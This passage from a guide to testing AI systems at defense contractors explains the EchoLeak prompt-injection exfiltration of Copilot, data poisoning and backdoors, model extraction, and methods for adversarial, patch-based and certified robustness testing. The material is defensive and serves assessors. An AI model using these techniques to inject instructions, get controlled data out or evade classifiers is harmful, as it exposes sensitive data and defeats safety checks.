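The repair closed one route. Adir Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". He expects a lasting fix to require a fundamental redesign of AI agents. Aim Labs warns that any application built around a language model may be vulnerable if it accepts untrusted input. The company sells a product against such attacks, so it has a reason to describe the danger as widespread. However, the dozen products Willison cites also suggest that it is widespread, and he was not selling a defense. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another flaw through which an outsider could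 obtain information from Copilot, according to stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). It is unclear from the short public description whether the attack resembled EchoLeak.

### What is in scope

The assessment has to cover every component that could cause or prevent such a failure. To decide how closely an assessor looks at each one, the CMMC rule sorts a Level 2 contractor's assets into five categories:

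- CUI assets process, store or transmit CUI, and the assessor checks them against all Level 2 requirements.
- Security protection assets, such as a firewall, provide security for the environment under assessment. The assessor checks them against the requirements relevant to what they do.
- Contractor risk managed assets could handle CUI, but company policy keeps CUI away from them. The assessor mainly reviews the documentation.
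- Specialized assets, such as factory machinery and test equipment, can handle CUI, but the company cannot fully secure them, and the assessor's review is lighter.
- Out-of-scope assets cannot handle CUI, protect nothing that does, and are separate from the systems that do.

The rule has no category for AI models, system prompts or retrieval indexes, so the placements in this table are judgments that a contractor should explain in its system security plan. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. A retrieval index is a searchable copy of documents from which the system picks passages for the model to read.

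| Component | Document assistant | Parts inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Language model and its server: CUI asset, because prompts contain CUI | Image classifier: CUI asset if the company trained it on photographs of controlled parts |
| Data | Index of the company's files: CUI asset | Labelled training photographs: CUI asset if they show controlled geometry |
| Instructions | System prompt: part of the model's configuration, and a safeguard if the plan relies on it | No prompt, but a score threshold below which the system rejects a part |
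| Filters | Checks on incoming text and on answers, and the mail gateway: security protection assets | A check that discards blurred photographs: part of the inspection station |
| Tools | File search and email: CUI assets | Camera, and the arm that removes rejected parts: specialized assets |
| Logs | Prompts, opened files and answers: CUI asset | Photographs, scores and decisions: CUI asset if the photographs are |
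| People | Engineers who use the answers and approve messages | Operators who recheck rejected parts, and the engineer who releases a batch |

Logs are easy to overlook. If the assistant's log stores whole prompts, it accumulates passages from controlled documents, and a company that sends its logs to an outside monitoring service may be sending CUI. A filter that reads CUI also falls into two asset categories, and the contractor should apply the stricter treatment.

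The inspector is harder to categorize. The station on the factory floor can reasonably count as a specialized asset, but the office server that holds the training photographs is an ordinary computer that the company can secure, so it should not get the lighter treatment. For the trained classifier, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the research nonprofit MITRE, offers a useful rule. If a model runs locally and does not change when it processes sensitive information, processing that information cannot cause the model to leak it. If the model does change, as it does in training, the organization has to treat the model itself as sensitive. CMMC does not adopt this rule, but it is a sensible default for a classifier trained on photographs of controlled parts.

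The table includes people because the rule's definition of an asset includes humans and both systems depend on them. If an engineer must approve each outgoing message, that approval is part of the safeguard, and a test that stops at the model's output does not cover it.

A general chatbot that staff aren't allowed to use with CUI would be a contractor risk managed asset. The document assistant can't be one, because the company installed it to search CUI.

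### A threat model for the document assistant

The attacker is an outsider who wants a controlled drawing. They know the company uses an AI assistant and may have read the product's public documentation, but they have not seen the system prompt. They have no login and cannot query the assistant. They can send the company a quotation, a data sheet or an email, so they control some of the text the assistant reads. They succeed if CUI reaches any place where they can read it.

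Reddy and Gujral describe almost the same attacker for EchoLeak. They also assume that the victim occasionally uses the assistant for normal work. A tester has to reproduce this use, because an injected document does nothing until somebody asks a question that leads the assistant to retrieve it.

Willison names three conditions that together make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to get data out. The document assistant meets all three. A contractor can protect itself by removing any one of them, but the third is easy to underestimate. A strict mail gateway would stop data from leaving by email, but Copilot could not send email on its own, and EchoLeak took the data out through an image address in the answer on the employee's screen. The contractor therefore needs a list of every way data can leave, including links and images in answers, web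 requests by the assistant's tools, and files the assistant saves in folders shared with suppliers.

A second attacker is an employee who is allowed to use the assistant but is not authorized for a particular project. This person can simply ask about the project, without using hidden text. If the index ignores the permissions on the original files, the assistant will answer from drawings that the employee cannot open. An assessor can test this with two accounts and a few questions.

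An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password could take the drawings without the assistant, so the ordinary assessment covers that case.

### A threat model for the parts inspector

The most plausible attacker works close to the production line, such as an operator under pressure to meet a quota or a supplier who wants the company to accept a bad batch. Both see the inspection results, so they can learn which parts the inspector tends to reject. Both can change a part's surface or its position under the camera, and the operator can also change the lighting. Neither can change the classifier's files. The attack succeeds if the inspector accepts a part that does not conform to its drawing.

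Another attacker may want the geometry of a controlled part and not care about the inspector's decisions. They would target the stored photographs or a copy of the classifier.

Most of the inspector's failures do not require an attacker. A new lamp, a different alloy or a film of coolant may be enough to cause one. A threat model does not cover such causes, so the contractor should also write a statement of operating conditions, listing the parts, materials, cameras and lighting for which it has evidence that the inspector works. Anything outside the list is a distribution shift, and the tester can use the list to decide which conditions to vary.

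### Which tests apply to which system

| Test | Document assistant | Parts inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability scan | Yes, for the server, libraries and web interface | Yes, with care, because a scan can disrupt factory equipment |
| Prompt injection | Yes, and first, because it reads outsiders' text and can open CUI | No, because the classifier takes no instructions |
| Adversarial inputs | Yes, against the filters, which an attacker will try to evade | Yes, because people near the line can alter a part or the scene |
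| Distribution shift | Yes, when the model or the kinds of documents change | Yes, and first, because conditions on the floor change often |
| Data poisoning | Review who can add files to the index | Review who takes and labels the training photographs |
| Model extraction | Low priority for a purchased model | Yes, if copies of the classifier or its scores leave the company |
| Training-data leakage | Only if the company trained the model on its own files | Yes, if the photographs show controlled parts |

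Prompt injection would apply to the inspector if the company replaced the classifier with a model that also reads text in images, because a label on a part could then contain an instruction to the model.

The document assistant has a "yes" for adversarial inputs because a filter that sorts text into "safe" and "suspicious" is a classifier, and the EchoLeak email was written to make that filter give the wrong answer. Adversarial inputs include text like this as well as the altered images people usually associate with the term.

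Requirement 3.12.1 covers only the table's tests of the assistant, and only where the contractor relies on the model or its filters to control the flow of CUI. The reason to test for the inspector's errors comes from the contract or from the danger to whoever uses the part. The contractor should record this reason with the result, so that a failed lighting test isn't mistaken for a security deficiency.

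The three main tests cover how a model responds to inputs when it is used. A contractor can create these inputs itself, even for a model it did not build. The last three rows need separate explanation because an assessor checks them at least partly through records and access controls.

**Data poisoning** can affect both the data a model learns from and the data it retrieves. A dishonest worker could poison the inspector's training data by labeling photographs of cracked brackets as good. A subtler attacker could plant a backdoor that makes the classifier accept any part with a particular mark but otherwise behave normally. Kressel and colleagues point out that a backdoor can be hard to detect, and that a trusted data set used for comparison may be incomplete or unrepresentative. Ordinary accuracy tests will not find the backdoor if the mark never appears in the test photographs, so a record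 of where the data came from and who could change it is better evidence. An attacker could poison the data the assistant retrieves by planting a false document in the index.

**Model extraction** is the theft of a model, either by copying its files or by training an imitation on its answers to many inputs. Someone with a copy of the inspector could use it to develop adversarial inputs in private, such as a mark that makes it accept a bad part. An assessor can check who may copy the files, how many queries an account can send, and whether the system reveals detailed scores when a plain accept or reject would do. The maker of a commercial language model has more to lose from extraction than the contractor that uses it, but the contractor should still assume that outsiders may learn its system prompt and keep passwords and CUI out of that prompt.

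**Training-data leakage** occurs when a model reveals information about its training data. A language model may repeat a passage it has memorized. With a classifier, an attacker may only learn whether a particular photograph was in the training set, though some attacks reconstruct features of the data. Attackers who already know part of a record can extract more of it, so a tester should try prompts that begin with real fragments from the company's files. The document assistant retrieves CUI through the index and the model is not trained on it, so this risk arises only if the contractor trains the model on its documents. The risk is a good reason to avoid that training.

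### Specialized assessments under CA-2(2)

Such tests already fit under SP 800-53 enhancement CA-2(2), "Specialized Assessments". Besides the forms named earlier, such as malicious user testing, its options include insider threat assessment and performance and load testing. The organization chooses which to carry out and how often.

Prompt injection tests fit under malicious user testing, although the name is slightly inaccurate because the malicious party in an indirect injection is not a user. The two-account test of the assistant's permissions belongs under insider threat assessment, and a search for memorized training data belongs under data leakage assessment. None of the assessment types NIST lists describes adversarial images or distribution shift, so the contractor would enter tests for these in the blank NIST left for other forms of assessment.

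CA-2(2) does not bind a Level 2 contractor on its own systems, but its headings are familiar and can be used in an assessment plan. Even an assessor who has never tested an AI model will know what malicious user testing is. The choice between announced and unannounced tests also matters for the document assistant, because engineers who know a test is under way will read each outgoing draft more carefully than usual. An announced test may therefore make human approval look stronger than it is.

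### What the published guides cover

No official guide gives a defense contractor a complete test plan for the two systems. The most useful source of vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defenses, which NIST completed on 24 March 2025, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). For predictive AI, the taxonomy covers evasion (adversarial inputs at the time of use), poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, it covers supply chain attacks, direct attacks through the user's prompt, and indirect prompt injection. Each class has an identifier that a contractor can cite in its plan. The taxonomy has no test procedures or passing scores, and because it is about attacks, it offers little on distribution shift, such as a classifier that fails under a new lamp.

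Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI for assessors. They warn that assessors who use criteria for traditional systems "may fail to address important AI-specific threats and vulnerabilities". They divide a system into its environment, AI platform, model and data, and list the relevant SP 800-53 controls for each threat to each part. They identify 100 controls that AI may affect and provide interview questions for assessors. The assessment itself stays largely the same, which suits a small company that already has a process in place.

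The questions help with planning and interviews, but an interview cannot show how often an injected document succeeds. SAFE-AI's advice on poisoning includes keeping baselines for data distributions and model performance. A contractor that keeps them will also notice many accidental shifts, even though SAFE-AI puts reliability out of scope, which seems to exclude distribution shift. Kressel and colleagues add that accidental threats can have consequences similar to deliberate ones, and that defenses for an AI system should address them.

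The defense department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) helps the department's own programs apply its risk management process to AI systems over their life cycle. It is more useful for choosing controls than for running tests, and it is not binding on a contractor's internal network. A company that hopes to sell its parts inspector to the department has more reason to read it, because the department's security staff may use it.

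The closest match for test procedures is the *AI Testing Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. It groups its tests by application, model, infrastructure and data, and it is the only one of these guides that includes tests for all of indirect prompt injection, evasion and robustness to new data. It has no official standing under CMMC. It also wasn't written around CUI, so the contractor still has to decide what counts as a leak. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, will help a tester less because it covers management outcomes.

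A small contractor could take attack names from NIST's taxonomy, interview questions from SAFE-AI and test procedures from OWASP. It would then need to match each test itself to one of the 110 requirements, or state that the test serves another purpose.

### NIST's draft overlays

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 directly. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026). An overlay is a set of controls adjusted for a particular technology or situation. One of the outline's two use cases is a system that predicts machine failures from sensor data, which is fairly similar to the parts inspector. The outline contains draft text for 11 controls and names almost 50 more for possible inclusion.

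Under NIST's draft text for RA-5, an organization would scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that it chooses based on risk. The scans would also cover machine learning frameworks, specialized libraries and model files, but the draft does not require scans to evaluate how the model handles an input. NIST attached the identifiers for two kinds of poisoning attack to RA-5, and attached the identifier for evasion to other controls, including impact analysis and the developer's threat modeling. Adversarial inputs would therefore need a separate test, even if the scan were tailored to AI.

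The proposed additions include CA-8, penetration testing, and CA-7, continuous monitoring, but not CA-2. This is probably partly because NIST assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, which includes CA-2, and has a working process for assessing controls. That can't be the whole explanation, because RA-5 and CA-7 are in the same baseline and NIST listed them anyway. NIST also described the list as incomplete and asked for suggestions, so the omission of CA-2 from the outline doesn't show that NIST sees no need to change how organizations assess AI systems.

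The baseline assumption causes a bigger problem for CMMC contractors. Because NIST left parts of the moderate baseline out of SP 800-171, a contractor that meets only the 110 requirements lacks some of the controls the overlay assumes. The gaps include independent assessment and SI-10, which covers validation of information entering a system and is the first control Reddy and Gujral match to the EchoLeak email. A contractor that adopts the overlay should first compare its own controls with the full baseline and decide which gaps matter for its AI tools. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

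NIST planned to publish the first full draft for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The newest overlay text on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is still the January outline, and the page was last updated on 20 October 2026. Separate volumes for generative AI and for agents would fit the document assistant better, but NIST does not expect to finish the series until 2027. Until then, a contractor that cites the overlay should give the date of the outline and call it a discussion draft.

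## How are adversarial inputs tested?

To test for adversarial inputs, a tester takes an input that the model handles correctly, changes it within a fixed limit, and checks whether the model's answer changes. For the parts inspector, the tester could start with a photograph of a cracked bracket that the classifier rejects. The tester then searches within the limit for a version that the classifier accepts. The search is the hardest part, because a failed search can mean either that the model is robust or that the tester searched badly.

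### The search as a maximization problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the problem with a loss function L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the input and y for the correct label. The attacker's problem is to

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S,

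where S is the set of changes the attacker may make. When developers train a model, they adjust θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs.

Testers usually define S by a budget, written ε, which limits the size of the change. They measure the size with a norm, and the choice of norm determines what kind of change counts as small:

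- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. An attacker may alter every pixel, but each one only slightly.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A few values may change a lot if the rest barely move.
- ℓ0 is the number of values that change, by any amount. A sticker is roughly an ℓ0 change, because it replaces a few pixels completely.

A typical budget for images is ℓ∞ 8/255. Each color value in an ordinary digital photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by up to 8. A test result means little without its norm and budget, since any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole picture.

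The result also depends on what the attacker knows. A "white box" attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. A "black box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include detailed scores or only a label. An operator at the parts inspector, for example, sees only "accept" or "reject".

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the tester cannot turn into errors within the budget. Suppose the inspector classifies 960 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the tester finds a successful change for 350 of those. Its "clean" accuracy is 96%, its robust accuracy is 61%, and the attack success rate is 350 out of 960, or 36%. A better search might have broken more of the remaining 610, so 61% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The contractor should also count results for cracked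 and sound parts separately, because the attacker in the inspector's threat model gains only when the inspector accepts a cracked part.

### A linear example

A simple inspector might measure three features in a photograph of a part, multiply them by the weights 2, −3 and 1, add the results and subtract 1 to get a score. It rejects the part if the score is positive. For a part with features (1, 0.2, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.9, so the inspector rejects it.

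An attacker may change each feature by up to e. They lower the score the most by reducing the first and third features, which have positive weights, by e and increasing the second by e. The score falls by 2e + 3e + e = 6e, so the decision can flip once e exceeds 0.15. With e = 0.16, the features become (0.84, 0.36, 0.34), the score is −0.06, and the inspector accepts the part.

The smallest change that flips the decision has a different size under other norms. In ℓ2 distance, it is about 0.24, which is 0.9 divided by √14, the length of the weight vector. An attacker who can change only one feature would choose the second, because it has the largest weight, and would have to raise it by more than 0.3. A budget in one norm therefore can't be compared directly with a budget in another.

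Random changes do much less damage. If the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each feature by 0.16, only one of the eight possible combinations flips the decision. The gap widens as the number of features grows, because random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculate that the best attack on a linear model with n features moves the score by e·m·n, where e is the most the attacker can change each feature and m is the average size of a weight. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

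Testing an inspector with grainy photographs therefore doesn't test it against adversarial inputs. Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

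Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this claim and finds that an original image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network. The network is also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the example above shows how small changes add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. It also understates the difficulty of an attack, because nobody can read the worst change to a deep network's input directly from its weights.

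### Gradient attacks

With full access, a tester can compute the gradient of the loss, which has one number for each pixel value and shows how quickly the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

adversarial x = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The tester computes the gradient ∇L for the correct label, keeps only the sign of each number, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction. In the linear example, this is the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a deep network, FGSM is only a quick first attempt, since the gradient may change direction after a short distance.

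Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Set any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat, often 20 to 100 times, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

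Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together. From these experiments, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss could exist. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under attack.

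### AutoAttack

PGD can still fail when a tester chooses its settings badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss function. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They found a published CIFAR-10 model for which nearly all the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work far better.

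AutoAttack, their remedy, combines four attacks that need no tuning:

- A version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same method with a loss based on differences between class scores, so that rescaling has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest change that produces an error, also with nine target classes.
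- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

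The parts inspector needs a modified version of AutoAttack, because the second attack's loss uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores and the inspector has only two classes, accept and reject. A tester can replace that loss with the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, and set the number of target classes to one. The assessment report should mention the change, because readers will otherwise assume the standard version was used.

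### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker without the model's parameters can still search for adversarial inputs by querying the model. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed squares of an image and keeps each change that brings the model's scores closer to a misclassification. If the system returns only the label, each query gives the attacker less information, so the attack usually takes more queries.

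An attacker can also build a substitute model, use full access to it to create adversarial inputs, and try those inputs on the real model. These transfer attacks work because different models often make the same mistakes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial images made for an adversarially trained network also fooled a separate, ordinary network 40.9% of the time. Transfer attacks are weaker than direct attacks, though. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept more than 64% accuracy under transfer and other query-type attacks, compared with 46% when the attacker had full access.

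An operator must place a part under the camera for each query to the inspector. At 20 seconds per part, 5,000 queries would take almost 28 hours, and a supervisor would probably notice. A transfer attack is more plausible for someone who has photographs of the parts and can train a classifier at home.

The tester has the classifier's files and should normally use them, even though the attacker does not have them. Full access saves time, and a model that withstands a thorough search for adversarial inputs by a tester who can see its parameters will probably withstand a weaker attacker too. If the model fails, the tester needs a second test with realistic access before claiming that an operator could make it fail too.

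Query attacks also suit the document assistant's text filters. Pixel norms don't apply to text, so the tester limits how many words may change and requires the altered message to still work as an instruction after passing the filter. An outsider can't query the contractor's own filter, but may be able to buy a copy to practice on if it is a commercial product.

### Why weak attacks flatter a defense

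A company can make its inspector look robust without making it safer. For example, it might add a step that rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. Small changes to a pixel then usually don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD finds nothing. But changes that push a pixel over the next rounding boundary may fool the classifier as easily as before.

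Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this problem was. They examined the nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and got around seven of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the three ways such defenses spoil the gradient. Some use an operation, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others change the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time. A third group passes the image through so many computation steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

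Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for defenses that use a rounding step and for defenses that use randomization. Against rounding, the tester runs the real defense forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against randomization, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. These are adaptive attacks, because the tester designs them around the particular defense.

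Evaluators now usually report several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an attack with the score-difference loss, and AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. The choice of attack can greatly affect the measured accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model that kept 51.31% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255. Another model in the same experiments, trained only against FGSM, scored 84.89% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack.

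A contractor can catch some bad tests with simple checks. If the attacker is allowed to change a photograph enough to turn it entirely grey, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. An attack that can only query the model should not do better than one with full access, which has strictly more information. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. A vendor who reports only one gradient attack, or who added a filter after the test, has given little evidence that the system resists adversarial inputs.

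### How robust are the best models?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table lists the most robust model for each dataset and budget, next to the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
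| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported, and because they used a weaker test than AutoAttack, the real improvement is even larger. But for about 18% of the images, changes that a person would barely notice still turn the best model's correct answer into an error. All four record holders date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no models from later years, so better ones may exist that nobody has entered.

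Few contractors should expect to match these figures. The model that scored 42.43% in the 2025 experiments used a faster, cheaper form of adversarial training, closer to what a small company could afford, and its clean accuracy was 79.81%. An ordinary classifier with no adversarial training will usually do very badly at these budgets. A low score for the parts inspector would therefore be unsurprising, and the contractor needs to decide in advance how it would respond.

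Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images even when it works. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design and found that clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. These figures may not carry over to machined parts. If they did, the inspector would misjudge about eight more parts in every hundred to protect against an attack that may never happen. A second camera angle or a human check of borderline parts may be a better use of the money.

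### Certified robustness

No number of failed attacks proves that a successful one doesn't exist. Certified methods offer a proof, though only for a limited kind of change. The best-known one for large networks is randomized smoothing, which turns an existing classifier into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
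2. Let the original classifier label every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of this smoothed classifier cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ is the probability that it gets the second most common label. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁, a tester who knows only p₁ can use the simpler formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains.

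Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the label "reject" has a probability of at least 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. No attack within that distance, known or unknown, can make the smoothed inspector accept the part.

A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can move by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.73, so the certificate does not cover a sticker that changes even one pixel that much. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without more information about the classifier than these probabilities.

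*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that larger values of σ give a larger radius but may reduce accuracy on clean images. This is a serious drawback for the inspector, because noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range could hide a hairline crack, and the classifier might then label most copies "accept". The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct, so a tester should report the share of photographs whose answer is both correct and certified at a stated radius.

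The tester also has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number of copies needed to certify a radius of 4σ at that confidence at roughly 100,000. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would need about 100 seconds to certify one photograph. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if the factory runs the faster original instead.

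### Stickers, marks and other physical attacks

The people in the inspector's threat model can touch the part, the lights and perhaps the camera, but they can't edit the photograph. The contractor therefore learns more from a physical test than from a digital one. A frequently cited example comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019), which funds the defense department's early-stage research. Someone altered a stop sign in a way that would not confuse a human driver, but the kind of model used in self-driving cars read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

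An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes an error when it appears anywhere in the picture. It can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only a small area. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that a purpose-made sticker could lead a model to miss an object or mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

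To design a patch, an attacker uses the same kind of search as PGD, but changes only the pixels within the patch and lifts the limit on how much each may change. Because the pattern must also work from different angles and in different light, the attacker simulates many versions of the scene at each step and looks for a pattern that succeeds in most of them. HEART, a defense testing library, lists GRAPHITE, a method of this kind, in its glossary. GRAPHITE limits the size and shape of the patch so that an attacker can apply it as stickers, and it works with either full access to the model or only the model's labels.

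For the parts inspector, a test could run as follows:

1. Choose cracked parts that the inspector rejects every time, even after an operator removes and replaces them.
2. Write down what the attacker may do, such as adding one sticker of up to a square centimeter, drawing with a marker, smearing oil or turning the part.
3. Try the simple tricks first. They need no knowledge of AI and are the most likely on a real factory floor.
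4. Design a patch with full access to the classifier, print it and attach it away from the crack.
5. Photograph each part at the real station, in several positions and under the usual range of lighting.
6. Repeat with a blank sticker and with a random pattern of the same size.

The last step shows why the classifier failed. If a blank sticker works as well as the patch, the classifier may be reacting to any unfamiliar object, and the contractor should train it to reject parts with stickers. If only the designed patch works, the attacker needs more skill and a way to develop the pattern. A sticker placed over the crack is ordinary concealment and would fool a human inspector too, but the contractor should still record it because the bad part would ship either way.

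Repeating a test several times with a handful of parts can reveal a weakness, but estimating how often it occurs requires a larger sample. The tester should also keep photographs of controlled parts inside the company's CUI boundary, because uploading them to an outside service to design a patch could be a worse security failure than anything the test finds.

### Tools and defense programs

Instead of programming these attacks, a contractor can use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the library covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data, and aims to support all popular machine learning frameworks. Newcomers may find it hard to choose among its many attacks and settings.

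The Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART), also from IBM Research, is a smaller selection for defense testing. It sorts its methods by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they need full access. It adds metadata for quality assurance and an application for users who write little code. According to HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, the library is connected with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a defense department program that develops software for testing AI. Contractors may find HEART useful because department testers could recognize its methods, but CMMC does not require it.

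Much of this work grew out of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a DARPA program. GARD's researchers built Armory, a testbed where developers can run repeatable attacks against a defense and change the scenario. Armory uses ART for the attacks (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *GARD* also lists APRICOT, a collection of photographs of physical patches, and a set of typical or deliberately flawed defenses for practice. According to DefenseScoop, the program was due to end in fiscal 2024, and DARPA gave some of its tools to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office.

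A newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete systems in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month effort to build an AI red team, a group authorized to act as the enemy. The team spends nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles and then does the same with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the program would run until at least mid-2027. It is unclear what the team has found so far.

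Two of SABER's design choices would also suit a small contractor. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team receives different amounts of information about the system, to show how much the attacker's access matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors, because a vehicle with both cameras and a laser scanner may recover when one is fooled. If the parts inspector has a scale or a second camera, testing the classifier alone could exaggerate the danger.

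### Are small-norm attacks realistic?

Critics object that nobody attacks a factory by adjusting 150,000 color values by a few steps each. Someone who could edit the photographs inside the inspection station would find it easier to replace the picture of a cracked part with one of a sound part. An attacker who can't edit them has no reason to keep the change in color values small, and could use a smear of oil as long as nobody on the factory floor objects to it.

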